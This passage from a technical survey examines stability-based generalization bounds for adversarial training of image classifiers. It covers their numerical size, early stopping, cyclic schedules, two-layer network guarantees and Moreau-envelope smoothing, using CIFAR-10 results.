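The theorem still establishes only that such overfitting is possible. The guaranteed excess is also small. For 34 or more passes, it is about min{α√T, 1}/24,000, which is at most about 0.00004. The loss involves no attack, but multiplying it by a factor of order η, which limits the gradient jumps to η, gives a version comparable to Xiao and colleagues' setting. The factor shrinks both the steps and the loss, so the excess becomes of order η²α√T and never exceeds order η. It vanishes with the perturbation radius, as it should, but it is only η/L times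 the best upper bound, which is of order Lηα√T. For η = 0.063 and L = 1, the upper bound is about 16 times larger, before counting the constants.

### The size of the bounds

With round numbers, the bounds come out far above real gaps. This calculation uses L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255, n = 50,000, batches of 128 and the usual schedule, with a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. An epoch has about 391 updates, so the step sizes add up to 3,906 + 195 + 20 = 4,121, and η = 2L_zε is about 0.063. Xiao and colleagues' bound, L(η + 2L/n)Σα, is then 259. The bound for general nonsmooth losses, which ignores the radius, has a leading term of L²√(Σα²) ≈ 20, multiplied by a constant that Bassily and colleagues put between 2 and 4.

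| Bound on the gap | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 150 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex loss (ordinary training) | 0.002 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Nonsmooth loss, any radius (leading term) | 2.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Radius-dependent | 2.5 | 245 | 258 | 259 |
| Radius-dependent, from squared distances | 0.18 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

The last row uses the refined recursion for convex losses, which tracks the squared distance between the two runs and gives √2·Lη√(Σα²) + 2L²Σα/n.

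For a loss between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 carries no information. The radius-dependent bound passes 1 after about 160 updates, less than halfway through the first epoch. It stays below 1 for the whole training schedule only if ε is under 0.026/255, about a fortieth of one brightness level. The radius-dependent bound is also looser than the radius-free bound it was meant to improve on, unless ε is below roughly 1.2/255 or 2.5/255, depending on the constant factor.

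Xiao and colleagues measured neither L nor L_z, so a defender of the bound can object to the values used here. The radius-dependent bound would fall below 1 if L·L_z were 1/300 instead of 1, but L_z could just as well be much larger, particularly for ℓ∞ attacks.

The common reading of such bounds as guides to trends, instead of as numbers, needs its own justification. With the constants above, the radius-dependent bound is 65 at ε = 2/255 and 259 at 8/255. Both values are too large to rule out any gap, so the theorem does not imply that the larger radius has the larger gap. Comparisons between early and late epochs have the same problem.

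The refined recursion does better. Its bound is still above 1 at 8/255, but it is 0.60 at 2/255, which would be a meaningful guarantee. However, the recursion assumes a convex loss. For nonconvex losses, Xiao and colleagues need the step sizes to decay like 1/t, which the usual schedule does not do, and the bound of Tian and Mao contains a factor that grows exponentially with T.

### The timing

By epoch 100, the radius-dependent bound has reached 95% of its final value and the radius-free bound more than 99%, so both have almost stopped rising when robust test accuracy starts to fall.

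Xiao and colleagues' explanation also involves the optimization error, which falls while the gap bound rises, so a turning point could in principle come late, but their formulas do not produce one on this schedule. They bound the optimization error by (D² + L²Σα²)/Σα, where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimizer. Without the D² term, which also hardly changes, the bound is 0.100 at epoch 100 and 0.095 at epoch 200. Neither part of the excess-risk bound changes notably when the learning rate drops.

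Informally, large steps keep the parameters bouncing around, and smaller steps let them settle and fit the training images much more closely. The stability bounds have no term for this effect. Under the bounds, smaller steps give two runs less opportunity to separate, but the measured gap widens quickly after the learning rate drops.

Xiao and colleagues' runs at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 are a partial reply, since robust test accuracy declined in them too. But 200 epochs at 0.01 give a step-size sum of only 781, while the usual schedule passes 781 at epoch 20 and reaches 3,906 before robust test accuracy begins to fall. For the same ε and constants, the bound is therefore lower in a run that is already deteriorating than in one that is still improving.

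The constants might change during training. Xiao and colleagues note that their L_z covers all parameters at once and suggest treating it as a function L_z(θ). The bound would then contain a sum of αₜL_z(θₜ), which could grow late in training if the network became more sensitive to its inputs. The step sizes after epoch 100 add up to only 215, so L_z(θ) would have to be about 18 times as large in the second half of training as in the first for the two halves to contribute equally. Such an increase is conceivable, since Liu and colleagues found much larger bounds on the rate of change for networks trained on hard images, and in Tian's experiments the attack's output became more sensitive to its starting image between epochs 80 and 120. But neither measured L_z(θ), and if its growth explains the timing, the theory would still need an explanation of why it grows.

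The worst-case results for SGD do not explain when test accuracy starts to fall either. In the construction of Vansover-Hager and colleagues, the overfitting is complete by the end of the second pass, whereas adversarially trained networks usually keep improving for dozens of passes.

### Large samples

More data exposes a different problem, which is clearest for a single pass over fresh examples. Suppose the robust loss is convex and L-Lipschitz, and let θ_D minimize the population risk R. One SGD step changes the squared distance to θ_D to

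‖θₜ − θ_D‖² − 2α⟨∇h(θₜ; z), θₜ − θ_D⟩ + α²‖∇h(θₜ; z)‖².

Because z is new, the expected value of ∇h(θₜ; z) is the gradient of R at θₜ, and by convexity the expected inner product is at least R(θₜ) − R(θ_D). Summing over n steps shows that the average of the parameters visited has expected excess risk at most D²/(2αn) + αL²/2. With α = D/(L√n), this equals DL/√n. The proof does not assume smoothness, so it covers adversarial training with exact attacks at any radius.

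For D = L = 1 and n = 50,000, the guarantee is 0.0045. With the same step size and η = 0.063, the radius-dependent stability bound is about 14. With 100 times as many examples, the guarantee improves to 0.00045 and the stability bound rises to 140. The radius-free bound stays between 2 and 4 at every sample size, and Bassily and colleagues pointed out that it is vacuous at this step size. Even the refined bound levels off at 0.089 instead of going to zero.

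The stability theorems bound the generalization gap, and in one pass that gap can be large but negative, which is harmless. There is therefore no contradiction here. But Xiao and colleagues explain test performance by adding the gap bound to the optimization error, and for one pass that sum increases with n while the actual test loss falls. Tian and Mao also object that the radius-dependent bound does not vanish as the sample grows. Their own bound vanishes at fixed T if the evaluation attack has a finite Lipschitz constant, but under sign-PGD it levels off above zero.

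Stability can still give a useful bound for less than one pass. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (2022) obtains an excess risk of order n^(−1/3) for nonsmooth convex losses after n^(2/3) steps, because SGD has only about an n^(−1/3) chance of having drawn the differing example by then. For n = 50,000, the bound is of order 0.03 and requires stopping after about 1,400 examples. The direct argument for a full pass gives a bound about one-sixth as large.

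Defenders of the stability account can fairly answer that adversarial training makes many passes over the data, and that the argument for fresh data fails once an example is reused. Vansover-Hager and colleagues agree that, in the worst case, stability bounds are useless in the first pass and tight from the end of the second. The large-sample objection therefore refutes the interpretation in which the extra term makes robust test error rise even with unlimited data, but it does not refute a stability account of multi-pass training.

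When training makes several passes over the data, the worst-case excess α√T no longer depends on the dataset size n. This fits poorly with the results of Wang and colleagues, where the decline in test accuracy nearly disappeared after they added 500,000 generated images. Livni's rate of d/n does depend on n, because the worst-case constructions need more parameters as the dataset grows. But a large Wide ResNet has tens of millions of parameters, far more than the 550,000 images in the enlarged dataset, so this rate would not predict the improvement either.

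### Exact learning curves for adversarial least squares

In a simple enough model, theory can predict the robust risk at every training step instead of bounding it. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) does this for models that depend on the input through a single linear combination, with inputs drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. Each SGD step uses a fresh example and the exact worst-case ℓ2 attack. As the input dimension grows, the random learning curve concentrates around the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations. In simulations of linear and logistic regression, the learning curves matched the predictions more closely in higher dimensions.

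Least squares with one Gaussian class shows how the attack changes training. Let C(θ) = ½E[(θ·x − y)²] be the clean risk. The attack adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of each error, and for Gaussian errors this gives

R(θ) = C + ε√(2/π) · ‖θ‖√(2C) + ½ε²‖θ‖².

Write q = ‖θ‖/√(2C), which is large when the errors are small compared with the weights. Differentiating R shows that the expected step is the same as in ordinary least squares with a penalty ½λ‖θ‖² on the weights, but with a learning rate and a penalty that change during training:

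α_eff = α(1 + ε√(2/π) · q), λ_eff = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/q) / (1 + ε√(2/π) · q).

For ε = 0.5, as q increases from 1 to 10, α_eff rises from 1.4α to 5α and λ_eff falls from 0.46 to 0.06. As the model fits better, the attack acts less like a penalty on the weights and more like a higher learning rate.

Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the robust minimizer. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example's gradient vanishes at the solution, so a small enough constant rate always works. In adversarial least squares, however, single-example gradients remain nonzero at the minimizer, so a step of fixed size moves the parameters away from it. The one-parameter regression example behaves the same way near its kink at a perfect fit. Here the persistent jumps produce fluctuations, which cannot be a sign of overfitting because every example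 is new.

An equation of this kind predicts the curve itself, so a measured curve that departs from the prediction would show that the theory is wrong, whereas a loose upper bound could still hold. The equation also shows how the radius, the learning rate and the shape of the data act together. But the present version uses a fresh example at every step, so it has no training set to overfit and cannot describe robust overfitting. Sabelli cites similar equations for ordinary SGD that makes several passes over its data. An adversarial version of those would predict training and test curves together, and it could show whether and when robust test loss starts to rise in a convex model, and how that depends on ε and n.

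### A measurement that could decide the matter

By the swap argument, the expected gap equals the average effect of replacing a training example, measured at that example. This average instability increases whenever the robust gap widens, whether the cause is kinks, memorized images or anything else. Showing that adversarially trained networks become unstable would therefore not settle whether jumps in the attack cause the increase, which remains an open question.

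Paired training runs like those of Hardt and colleagues could answer it. Two networks would train adversarially from the same random seed on datasets that differ in one image, past epoch 100 and at several radii. At each step on a shared image x, let x_u and x_v be the attacked versions that the two networks' parameters u and v produce. The difference between their gradients splits into two parts:

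[∇g(u; x_u) − ∇g(v; x_u)] + [∇g(v; x_u) − ∇g(v; x_v)].

The first bracket compares two networks on the same input, a difference that also occurs in ordinary training. The second exists only because the attack depends on the parameters, and Xiao and colleagues bound it by 2L_zε. Recording both would show how large the jumps are in practice and whether they grow around the time robust test accuracy starts to fall.

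A more decisive test would intervene in training by giving the second network, from some epoch onward, the attacked images computed for the first. This removes the second bracket on every shared image. If jumps in the attack drive the instability, the two networks should then differ much less in their robust loss on the replaced image. If the difference stays as large, the instability comes from elsewhere, and the bounds built on those jumps describe the wrong mechanism.

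Nonconvex training can amplify any small disturbance, even rounding errors, so the experiment needs control pairs of networks that train on the same data and differ only by a tiny change in the initial parameters. The effect of a single image is also noisy, so replacing several hundred images at once, and comparing the loss on them with the loss on images that neither network trained on, would give a clearer signal for the same amount of computation.

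## Early stopping: what the theory predicts and what it achieves

Early stopping means using a model saved before the end of training. Stability theory supports this because the bound on the robust generalization gap grows with every step while the bound on the optimization error shrinks, so their sum has a minimum.

### The stopping time that minimizes the bound

For a convex loss and a fixed step size α, Xiao and colleagues bound the excess risk after T steps by

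AαT + D²/(αT) + L²α, with A = Lη + 2L²/n and η = 2L_zε.

D is again the distance from the starting point to the minimizer. The derivative with respect to T is zero when Aα = D²/(αT²), which gives

T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)).

At T* the bound equals 2D√A + L²α.

With D = 10, α = 0.01, L = L_z = 1 and n = 50,000, T* is about 4,000 updates for ε = 8/255, or ten epochs in batches of 128. For ε = 0, it is about 158,000 updates, or 400 epochs. The formula agrees with the broad observation that adversarial training overfits much sooner than ordinary training. But for ε = 8/255, the bound at T* is 5.0, more than twice the cross-entropy loss of a network that guesses uniformly among ten classes, which is 2.3.

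Nobody can compute T* for a real network, because D depends on the minimizer that training is meant to find, and L and L_z have to hold for all parameters. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that T* is unknown in practice and suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop.

T* also depends on how tight the proof is. With the sharper convex bound, which tracks squared distances and replaces LηαT with √2·Lηα√T, the best stopping time for the same constants is about 69,000 updates, where the bound is 0.42. The training algorithm is the same, so the 17-fold difference in the recommended stopping time comes from the proof alone.

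On the usual schedule, which starts at a learning rate of 0.1, the original formula puts the best stopping point at about 400 updates, just past the first epoch, and the sharper bound puts it at about nine epochs. Robust test accuracy peaks shortly after epoch 100. Raising D to about 980 would move T* to epoch 100, but the bound at that point would be about 490. With D = 10, the formula also puts the stopping point for ordinary training at 40 epochs of this schedule, although longer ordinary training rarely does harm.

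Hosseini and colleagues find the same trade-off when training is spread over K agents with N examples each, and conclude that early stopping is necessary. They add that collaboration allows more training without overfitting, but in their bound this holds only while L/(KN) is not small compared with L_zε.

### Cyclic learning rates

A cyclic schedule raises the learning rate linearly from zero to a peak and then lowers it linearly back to zero. If the peak is 2α, the step sizes over T steps add up to αT, as they do at a fixed rate of α, so Xiao and colleagues' bound on the gap is the same. But cyclic schedules usually converge in fewer steps, which makes the bound smaller. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe a cyclic learning rate as another form of early stopping.

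As the paper acknowledges, the theory does not explain why fewer steps are enough. The paper's optimization bound is slightly worse for a cyclic schedule of the same length, because the sum of the squared step sizes is a third larger.

Rice and colleagues had already observed something similar with single-step attacks. With a 50-epoch cyclic schedule, training ended at 53.2% robust test error, close to the 53.7% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run on the step schedule. Shorter cyclic runs underperformed and longer ones overfitted, so choosing the length of a cyclic run is a way of choosing when to stop.

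Their 200-epoch cyclic run with PGD is harder to reconcile with the bound. Its learning rate peaked at 0.2, so its step sizes add up to about 7,800. On the step schedule, robust test accuracy starts to fall when the sum reaches about 3,900. If the sum determined when to stop, the cyclic run's robust test accuracy should have peaked around the midpoint, but its best checkpoint came near the end.

### Stopping on a validation set

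In practice, people can use early stopping without the theory. As described earlier, Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a checkpoint, and its robust test error was within 0.2 percentage points of the best checkpoint's. A robust error measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but comparisons between checkpoints are less noisy because all of them are evaluated on the same images.

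Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over PGD training. Its public code trained for only 76 epochs, stopping one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. TRADES also overfits when trained to convergence. Plain PGD training with the same architecture reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint under the same 20-step attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. Both checkpoints were the best on the test set, and a difference of one or two points between single runs means little, but much of the apparent advantage of TRADES clearly came from when training stopped. In later results from Robey and colleagues, TRADES also led PGD training at the best checkpoints under one attack and trailed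 it under another.

Rice and colleagues then compared early stopping with other remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting. Two of these, ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization, penalize the absolute and squared size of the weights, respectively. Cutout masks a square patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives test error in percent for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

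| Method | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2 | 47.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |

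No other method ended training with a lower robust error than the early-stopping checkpoint, which was chosen using the validation images. The paper gives two different final errors for the ℓ2 penalty, but both are worse than early stopping. Most methods gained almost nothing when combined with early stopping. The exception was the semi-supervised method, whose robust error fluctuated over a range of almost ten points late in training rather than climbing steadily, so choosing a good checkpoint still mattered.

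The learning rate after the first drop also affects the robust error of the best checkpoint. Lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.006 reduced the error from 46.7% to 46.0%, and raising it to 0.05 increased the error to 49.3%. Early stopping can only select among the checkpoints from a run, so it does not replace tuning the schedule.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy often keeps improving while robust accuracy falls, so stopping early usually gives up some clean accuracy. Yan and colleagues recently measured this for several networks trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, choosing the best checkpoint on a small validation set. The table gives accuracy in percent. ViT-B and ViT-L are a medium and a large vision transformer.

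| Network | Optimizer | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SGD | 45.8 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Muon | 43.9 | 43.7 | 78.0 | 85.7 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | SGD | 44.1 | 37.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Muon | 46.7 | 43.8 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| ViT-B | SGD | 31.0 | 26.2 | 64.7 | 71.6 |
| ViT-B | Muon | 30.4 | 19.9 | 60.7 | 66.3 |
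| ViT-L | SGD | 34.3 | 25.6 | 70.2 | 72.3 |

The effect of early stopping on clean accuracy varies widely. For the Wide ResNet trained with SGD, stopping early raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. For PreActResNet-18 trained with Muon, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.7. With SGD on ImageNet, there was no trade-off, since the best checkpoint also had higher clean accuracy (56.0% against 51.0%).

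The attack used for validation also matters. Yan and colleagues always selected checkpoints by ℓ∞ accuracy, even for networks trained against other attacks. They trained one Wide ResNet-34-10 with SGD against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the summed change over all pixels. The selected checkpoint had 47.6% clean accuracy and 33.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, compared with 83.9% and 51.0% for the last checkpoint. Its ℓ∞ accuracy was only 2.6 points higher.

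Robustness to one attack can also fall sharply while robustness to another barely changes. In a wider network trained with Muon against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the last, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon needs early stopping just as SGD does.

Researchers still validate against attacks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), which compares methods for making networks robust, attacks the validation images with PGD after every epoch and uses the results to decide when to stop training.

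### A guarantee for two-layer networks

The formula for T* assumes a convex loss. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, derived guarantees for a nonconvex model, a binary classifier with one hidden layer of m units. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights θ, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The loss is logistic, and the activation function is smooth, with its slope bounded by 1 and the slope's rate of change bounded by H. The theorems hold for any data distribution and any set of perturbations. To keep the formulas short, we assume that every input has length at most 1, even after an attack.

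Their main observation is that this robust loss is almost convex. When the parameters move a distance r, the network's output differs from its linear approximation by at most Hr²/(2√m). The logistic loss is convex with slope at most 1, so for a fixed input, the loss as a function of the parameters falls below its linear approximation by at most the same amount. Taking the maximum over attacked inputs preserves this property, although the resulting loss is no longer smooth. The robust loss is therefore weakly convex, meaning that adding H‖θ‖²/(2√m) makes it convex. This added term is small in a wide network.

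Consider two full-batch runs on neighbouring datasets, with parameters u and v, and attacks that come within ρ of the highest loss in the perturbation set. A step on the shared examples turns the squared distance between the runs into at most

(1 + 2αH/√m)‖u − v‖² + 4α² + 4αρ.

The 4α² comes from the kinks, as in the proof by Bassily and colleagues. The differing example adds up to 2α/n to the distance at each step. After T steps, the distance is of order

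α√T + αT/n + √(ραT),

provided that the factors 1 + 2αH/√m do not compound to a large number. The width requirement m ≥ H²α²(T + 1)² ensures this. For a given network, it limits training to about √m/(Hα) steps, and Zhang, Wang and Arora interpret the limit as early stopping. With H = 1, α = 0.01 and m = 10,000, it is about 10,000 steps.

This limit has little to do with robust overfitting. It does not depend on ε and applies equally to ordinary training. It also disappears as the network gets wider, whereas Rice and colleagues found a late decline at every width they tried. Past the limit, the proof no longer bounds the distance, but the theorem does not imply that test accuracy falls.

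Converting stability into a bound on test loss imposes a stricter limit. The slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself, so when the loss is small, moving the parameters changes it little. If δ bounds the distance between the runs and is below 1, the expected robust test loss is at most 1/(1 − δ) times the expected robust training loss. With δ = 0.1, the test loss is at most 11% higher. But at a constant step size of 0.01, the bound on δ reaches 1 after about 900 steps, regardless of the network's width. Keeping it below 1 therefore requires a smaller step size for a longer planned run.

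The main guarantee covers the best of the models visited during training:

min over t ≤ T of E[R(θₜ)] ≤ (1/(1 − δ)) · ( E[ min over θ of { R_S(θ) + 2‖θ − θ₀‖²/(αT) } ] + α/2 + ρ ).

The inner minimum is small if some network near the starting point θ₀ has a low robust training loss. This term replaces an assumption about the data. If no robust network exists near θ₀, the theorem still holds but gives only a weak guarantee.

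With α of order 1/√T, m at least of order T and accurate enough attacks, the guarantee becomes

1.1·R(θ) + O((‖θ − θ₀‖² + 1)/√T)

for every choice of θ, as long as T is at most of order n². A good initialization, such as a pretrained model, makes ‖θ − θ₀‖ small. If an almost perfectly robust network lies within a constant distance of it, the best robust test loss is of order 1/√T, and of order 1/n at T = n². Random initialization is less promising, since Zhang, Wang and Arora cite an earlier proof that robustness is at odds with "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly leave their random starting values. For CIFAR-10, T = n² means 2.5 billion steps and a hidden layer with a number of units of the same order.

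In this version, longer runs give better guarantees, because the step size shrinks as T grows. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a point at which robust test loss starts to rise. The result for SGD doesn't either, because it assumes a fresh example at every step.

Their second theorem removes the α√T term by replacing the average robust loss with its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of it (the next section covers its use as a practical algorithm):

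M(θ) = min over u of { R_S(u) + ‖u − θ‖²/(2τ) }.

For small τ, the envelope is smooth with constant 1/τ, and it lies below the robust loss by at most about τ. Steps of size α ≤ τ then hardly separate the runs. Replacing one example moves the minimizing u by only about 2τ/n, which changes the envelope's gradient, (θ − u)/τ, by about 2/n. If training finds u to within ρ₂ of the minimum, the distance after T steps is of order

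αT/n + αT√(ρ₂/τ).

With exact minimization only αT/n remains, as for a smooth loss in ordinary training.

This extra stability doesn't improve the rate in their corollary, which is again 1.1·R(θ) plus a term of order 1/√T, for T up to n². The envelope must stay close to the robust loss, so τ has to be small, and the step size cannot exceed τ. The method also needs much more computation because every step requires solving a min-max problem. The corollary requires an accuracy ρ₂ of order T^(−3/2). To reach it, a standard subgradient method, which takes gradient-like steps on a loss with kinks, would need on the order of T inner steps, each with new attacks, so training would take on the order of T² rounds of attacks instead of T.

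The envelope can save outer steps when even the best network has a substantial robust loss. In that case, the factor 1/(1 − δ) adds an error proportional to δ. Reducing the total excess risk to order 1/√n takes about n² steps of ordinary adversarial training but only about n steps on the envelope. Solving the inner problems with the same subgradient method, though, would take more computation than this saves.

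### Whether early stopping supports the stability account

If robust test accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, keeping the model from the peak must help, whatever caused the fall. The success of early stopping is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory. In the memorization accounts, early stopping works because the network has not yet fitted the hard images. In Fu and Wang's theory of very wide networks, it works because the effect of the attacks on the trained model has not yet worn off. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes the fall to statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the distribution it comes from. It also repeats Rice and colleagues' finding that standard regularizers do no better than early stopping.

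A finite stopping time can also arise without any attack. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) derives one from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. It compares its rule with an older formula by Advani and colleagues (2020), which is easy to derive for linear regression. Suppose that gradient descent fits the coefficient along one direction of the data at rate λ, that the true coefficient has variance s², and that noise in the labels gives the fully fitted coefficient an error of variance σ²/λ. After time t, the expected squared error is

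e^(−2λt)s² + (1 − e^(−λt))²σ²/λ.

The first term is signal not yet learned, and the second is noise already fitted. Their sum is smallest at

t = (1/λ) · ln(1 + λs²/σ²).

Training should stop sooner when the labels are noisier. The 2026 rule has a similar form, with the logarithm of a ratio between an informative part of the data and a nuisance part.

The stability account would gain support if it correctly predicted when to stop training. One of two easily tested predictions from the formula for T* is that, at a constant learning rate, reducing ε from 8/255 to 2/255 should about double the stopping time, from 4,000 to 8,000 updates with the constants used above. Xiao and colleagues ran constant-rate experiments at these radii, but they report how fast robust accuracy falls, not when it peaks.

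The theory also predicts that, at ε = 8/255, the number of training examples n barely affects the stopping time T*. Increasing n from 50,000 to 550,000 changes T* by about one update, because the term in ε is so much larger than 2L²/n. But if the decline starts once the network has seen each image a certain number of times, the stopping time should grow in proportion to n. Training on 10,000 and on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at the same constant learning rate would test this. If T* is right, robust accuracy should peak after nearly the same number of updates in both runs (the sharper bound allows a factor of about 1.4). The peak should take about five times as many updates on the larger set if the timing depends on the number of passes over the data.

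Wang and colleagues' experiments favour the second possibility, since adding generated images nearly removed the late decline when the number of updates was held fixed. A stopping time that does not depend on dataset size does not explain this pattern.

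## Smoothing the training problem: Moreau envelopes and weight averaging

Rather than stopping training early, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the training algorithm to remove the term that depends on the perturbation radius from the stability bound. Their method minimizes the Moreau envelope of the robust loss, the smoothed loss that also appears in the theorem for two-layer networks. It is closely related to weight averaging, a simpler technique already in use, and the experiments do not clearly distinguish between the two methods.

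### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps two parameter vectors, the network's current parameters θ and a reference point u. For a fixed u, the inner problem is

minimize over θ: R_S(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖².

Here R_S is the average robust loss on the training set, and p sets the strength of a pull towards u. Write θ(u) for the minimizer. The minimum value, as a function of u, is the Moreau envelope M(u). Each round has three steps:

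1. Hold u fixed and train adversarially on the inner problem. Each update attacks an image as usual and then sets θ ← θ − α[∇g(θ; x̃, y) + p(θ − u)].
2. Stop when θ is close enough to θ(u).
3. Move the reference point part of the way towards θ, by setting u ← u + s(θ − u) with s between 0 and 1.

The final reference point is the trained model. The gradient of the envelope at u is p(u − θ(u)), so the third step is gradient descent on M with step size s/p. For a convex loss, M and R_S have the same minimizers, because the pull is zero when θ equals u.

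In the earlier regression example, the slope jumps from −0.18 to 0.22 at θ = 1, and the envelope removes this kink. With p = 1, θ = 1 solves the inner problem for every reference point u between 0.82 and 1.22, so the envelope's slope over that range is u − 1, which rises steadily from −0.18 to 0.22. Two SGD runs can jump past each other at the kink, but reference points at 0.99 and 1.01 both move towards 1, and with s = 0.1 the distance between them shrinks by a tenth.

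### Why it is stable

Consider the inner problem for two neighbouring datasets S and S′ with the same reference point. The two objectives differ only in one example's loss, divided by n. At the minimizer for S′, the gradient of the objective for S therefore has length at most 2L/n. The pull makes that objective p-strongly convex if the robust loss is convex, so at distance r from its own minimizer its gradient has length at least pr. The two minimizers are therefore at most

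2L/(np)

apart. With L = p = 1 and n = 50,000, that is 0.00004. The argument doesn't use smoothness, and it works at kinks with subgradients in place of gradients.

The reference points of two runs also differ from each other after the first round. For a convex loss, moving u by some distance moves θ(u) by at most the same distance. If δₜ is the distance between the reference points after t rounds, then

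δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − s)δₜ + s(δₜ + 2L/(np)) = δₜ + 2Ls/(np).

After T rounds, the gap is at most 2L²(s/p)T/n, which is Hardt and colleagues' bound for smooth convex losses with step size s/p. It doesn't include the term in ε or the √T term for kinks, and it goes to zero as n grows with T fixed.

The bound still grows with T, so on this theory the algorithm would eventually overfit, as ordinary training would. But its best trade-off between generalization and optimization error is much better than SGD's. Gradient descent on the envelope has an optimization error of at most D²p/(2sT). Adding the two bounds and choosing the best T gives 2DL/√n, which is 0.09 for D = 10 and L = 1. The corresponding figure for SGD at its best stopping time, with ε = 8/255, is 5.0, or 0.42 with the sharper SGD bound. With p = s = 1, the best T for the envelope method is about 1,100 rounds.

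### Weakly convex losses

Network losses are not convex, so Xiao and colleagues also analyzed weakly convex losses, for which R_S becomes convex once (ω/2)‖θ‖² is added. If the clean loss is β-smooth in θ for every input, this holds with ω = β for any attack, because taking the maximum over attacked inputs preserves weak convexity.

The pull has to be stronger than the negative curvature, so the theorem needs p > ω. The inner problem is then (p − ω)-strongly convex and its minimizers for neighbouring datasets are at most 2L/(n(p − ω)) apart. But moving u can now move θ(u) further than u itself moved, by a factor of up to p/(p − ω), and the recursion becomes

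δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + sω/(p − ω))δₜ + 2Ls/(n(p − ω)).

With a constant s, this allows the distance to grow exponentially. If s shrinks like c/t, the distance is of order T^q/n with q = cω/(p − ω). For p = 2ω and c = 1/2, it grows like √T/n. The SGD bound that the 2024 paper quotes for comparison has an additional term of order εT^q.

Xiao and colleagues describe the method as the first uniformly stable algorithm for weakly convex, nonsmooth problems. The condition p > ω matters for the experiments because when p ≤ ω, the inner problem may have several minima, and a single example could determine which one training finds.

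### How accurately the inner problem must be solved

These bounds assume an exact solution to the inner problem. If each run's θ differs from that solution by up to ν, every round can add another 2sν to the distance between the reference points. In the convex case, the added distance stays within the main term only if ν is at most L/(np), which is 0.00002 for L = p = 1 on CIFAR-10.

On a nonsmooth, strongly convex loss, SGD comes within a distance of order L/(p√N) of the minimizer after N steps. Reaching the required accuracy therefore takes on the order of n² steps, as Xiao and colleagues also state in their appendix. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion steps per round and nearly three trillion over 1,100 rounds, and each step requires a new attack. Plain SGD reaches an excess risk of the same order in only about n² steps in total, and Xing and colleagues had called even that impractical.

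The abstract nevertheless claims uniform stability "without incurring additional computational overhead". The practical version can avoid that overhead by taking few inner steps, but the theorem then no longer applies. For a short inner run at an ordinary step size, the available guarantee is the earlier one for SGD on strongly convex losses, which bounds the distance between the inner solutions by η/p + 2L/(np). With p = 1 and η = 0.063, the first term is about 1,600 times the second, so the bound again depends on ε.

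### Weight decay and proximal methods

Weight decay also adds a quadratic penalty, but its reference point is fixed at zero. It makes a convex loss strongly convex but changes the solution. In the regression example, a penalty of θ²/2 moves the minimizer from 1 to about 0.69. A Moreau penalty of the same strength leaves the minimizer at 1 because its reference point also moves to 1.

For a convex loss, the same argument as for the inner problem shows that an exact minimizer of the robust loss with weight decay μ also has a generalization gap of at most 2L²/(μn). With L = 1 and the usual decay of 0.0005, this bound is 0.08, and it has no separate term for the kinks. The ε term in the SGD bounds therefore comes from taking finite steps across kinks, and any method that solves a strongly convex problem accurately enough avoids it. Because the reference point in the Moreau envelope moves, the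 quadratic penalty can be strong without biasing the weights towards zero.

Weight decay of that strength would harm real networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with several weight decay values: 45.7% with none, 50.8% at 0.0005 and 47.6% at 0.005.

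Proximal methods are more closely related. The proximal point algorithm is the case s = 1, in which the reference point moves all the way to the inner solution. The convex stability bound also covers this case. A smaller s makes the reference point a running average of successive inner solutions.

### What theory says about weight averaging

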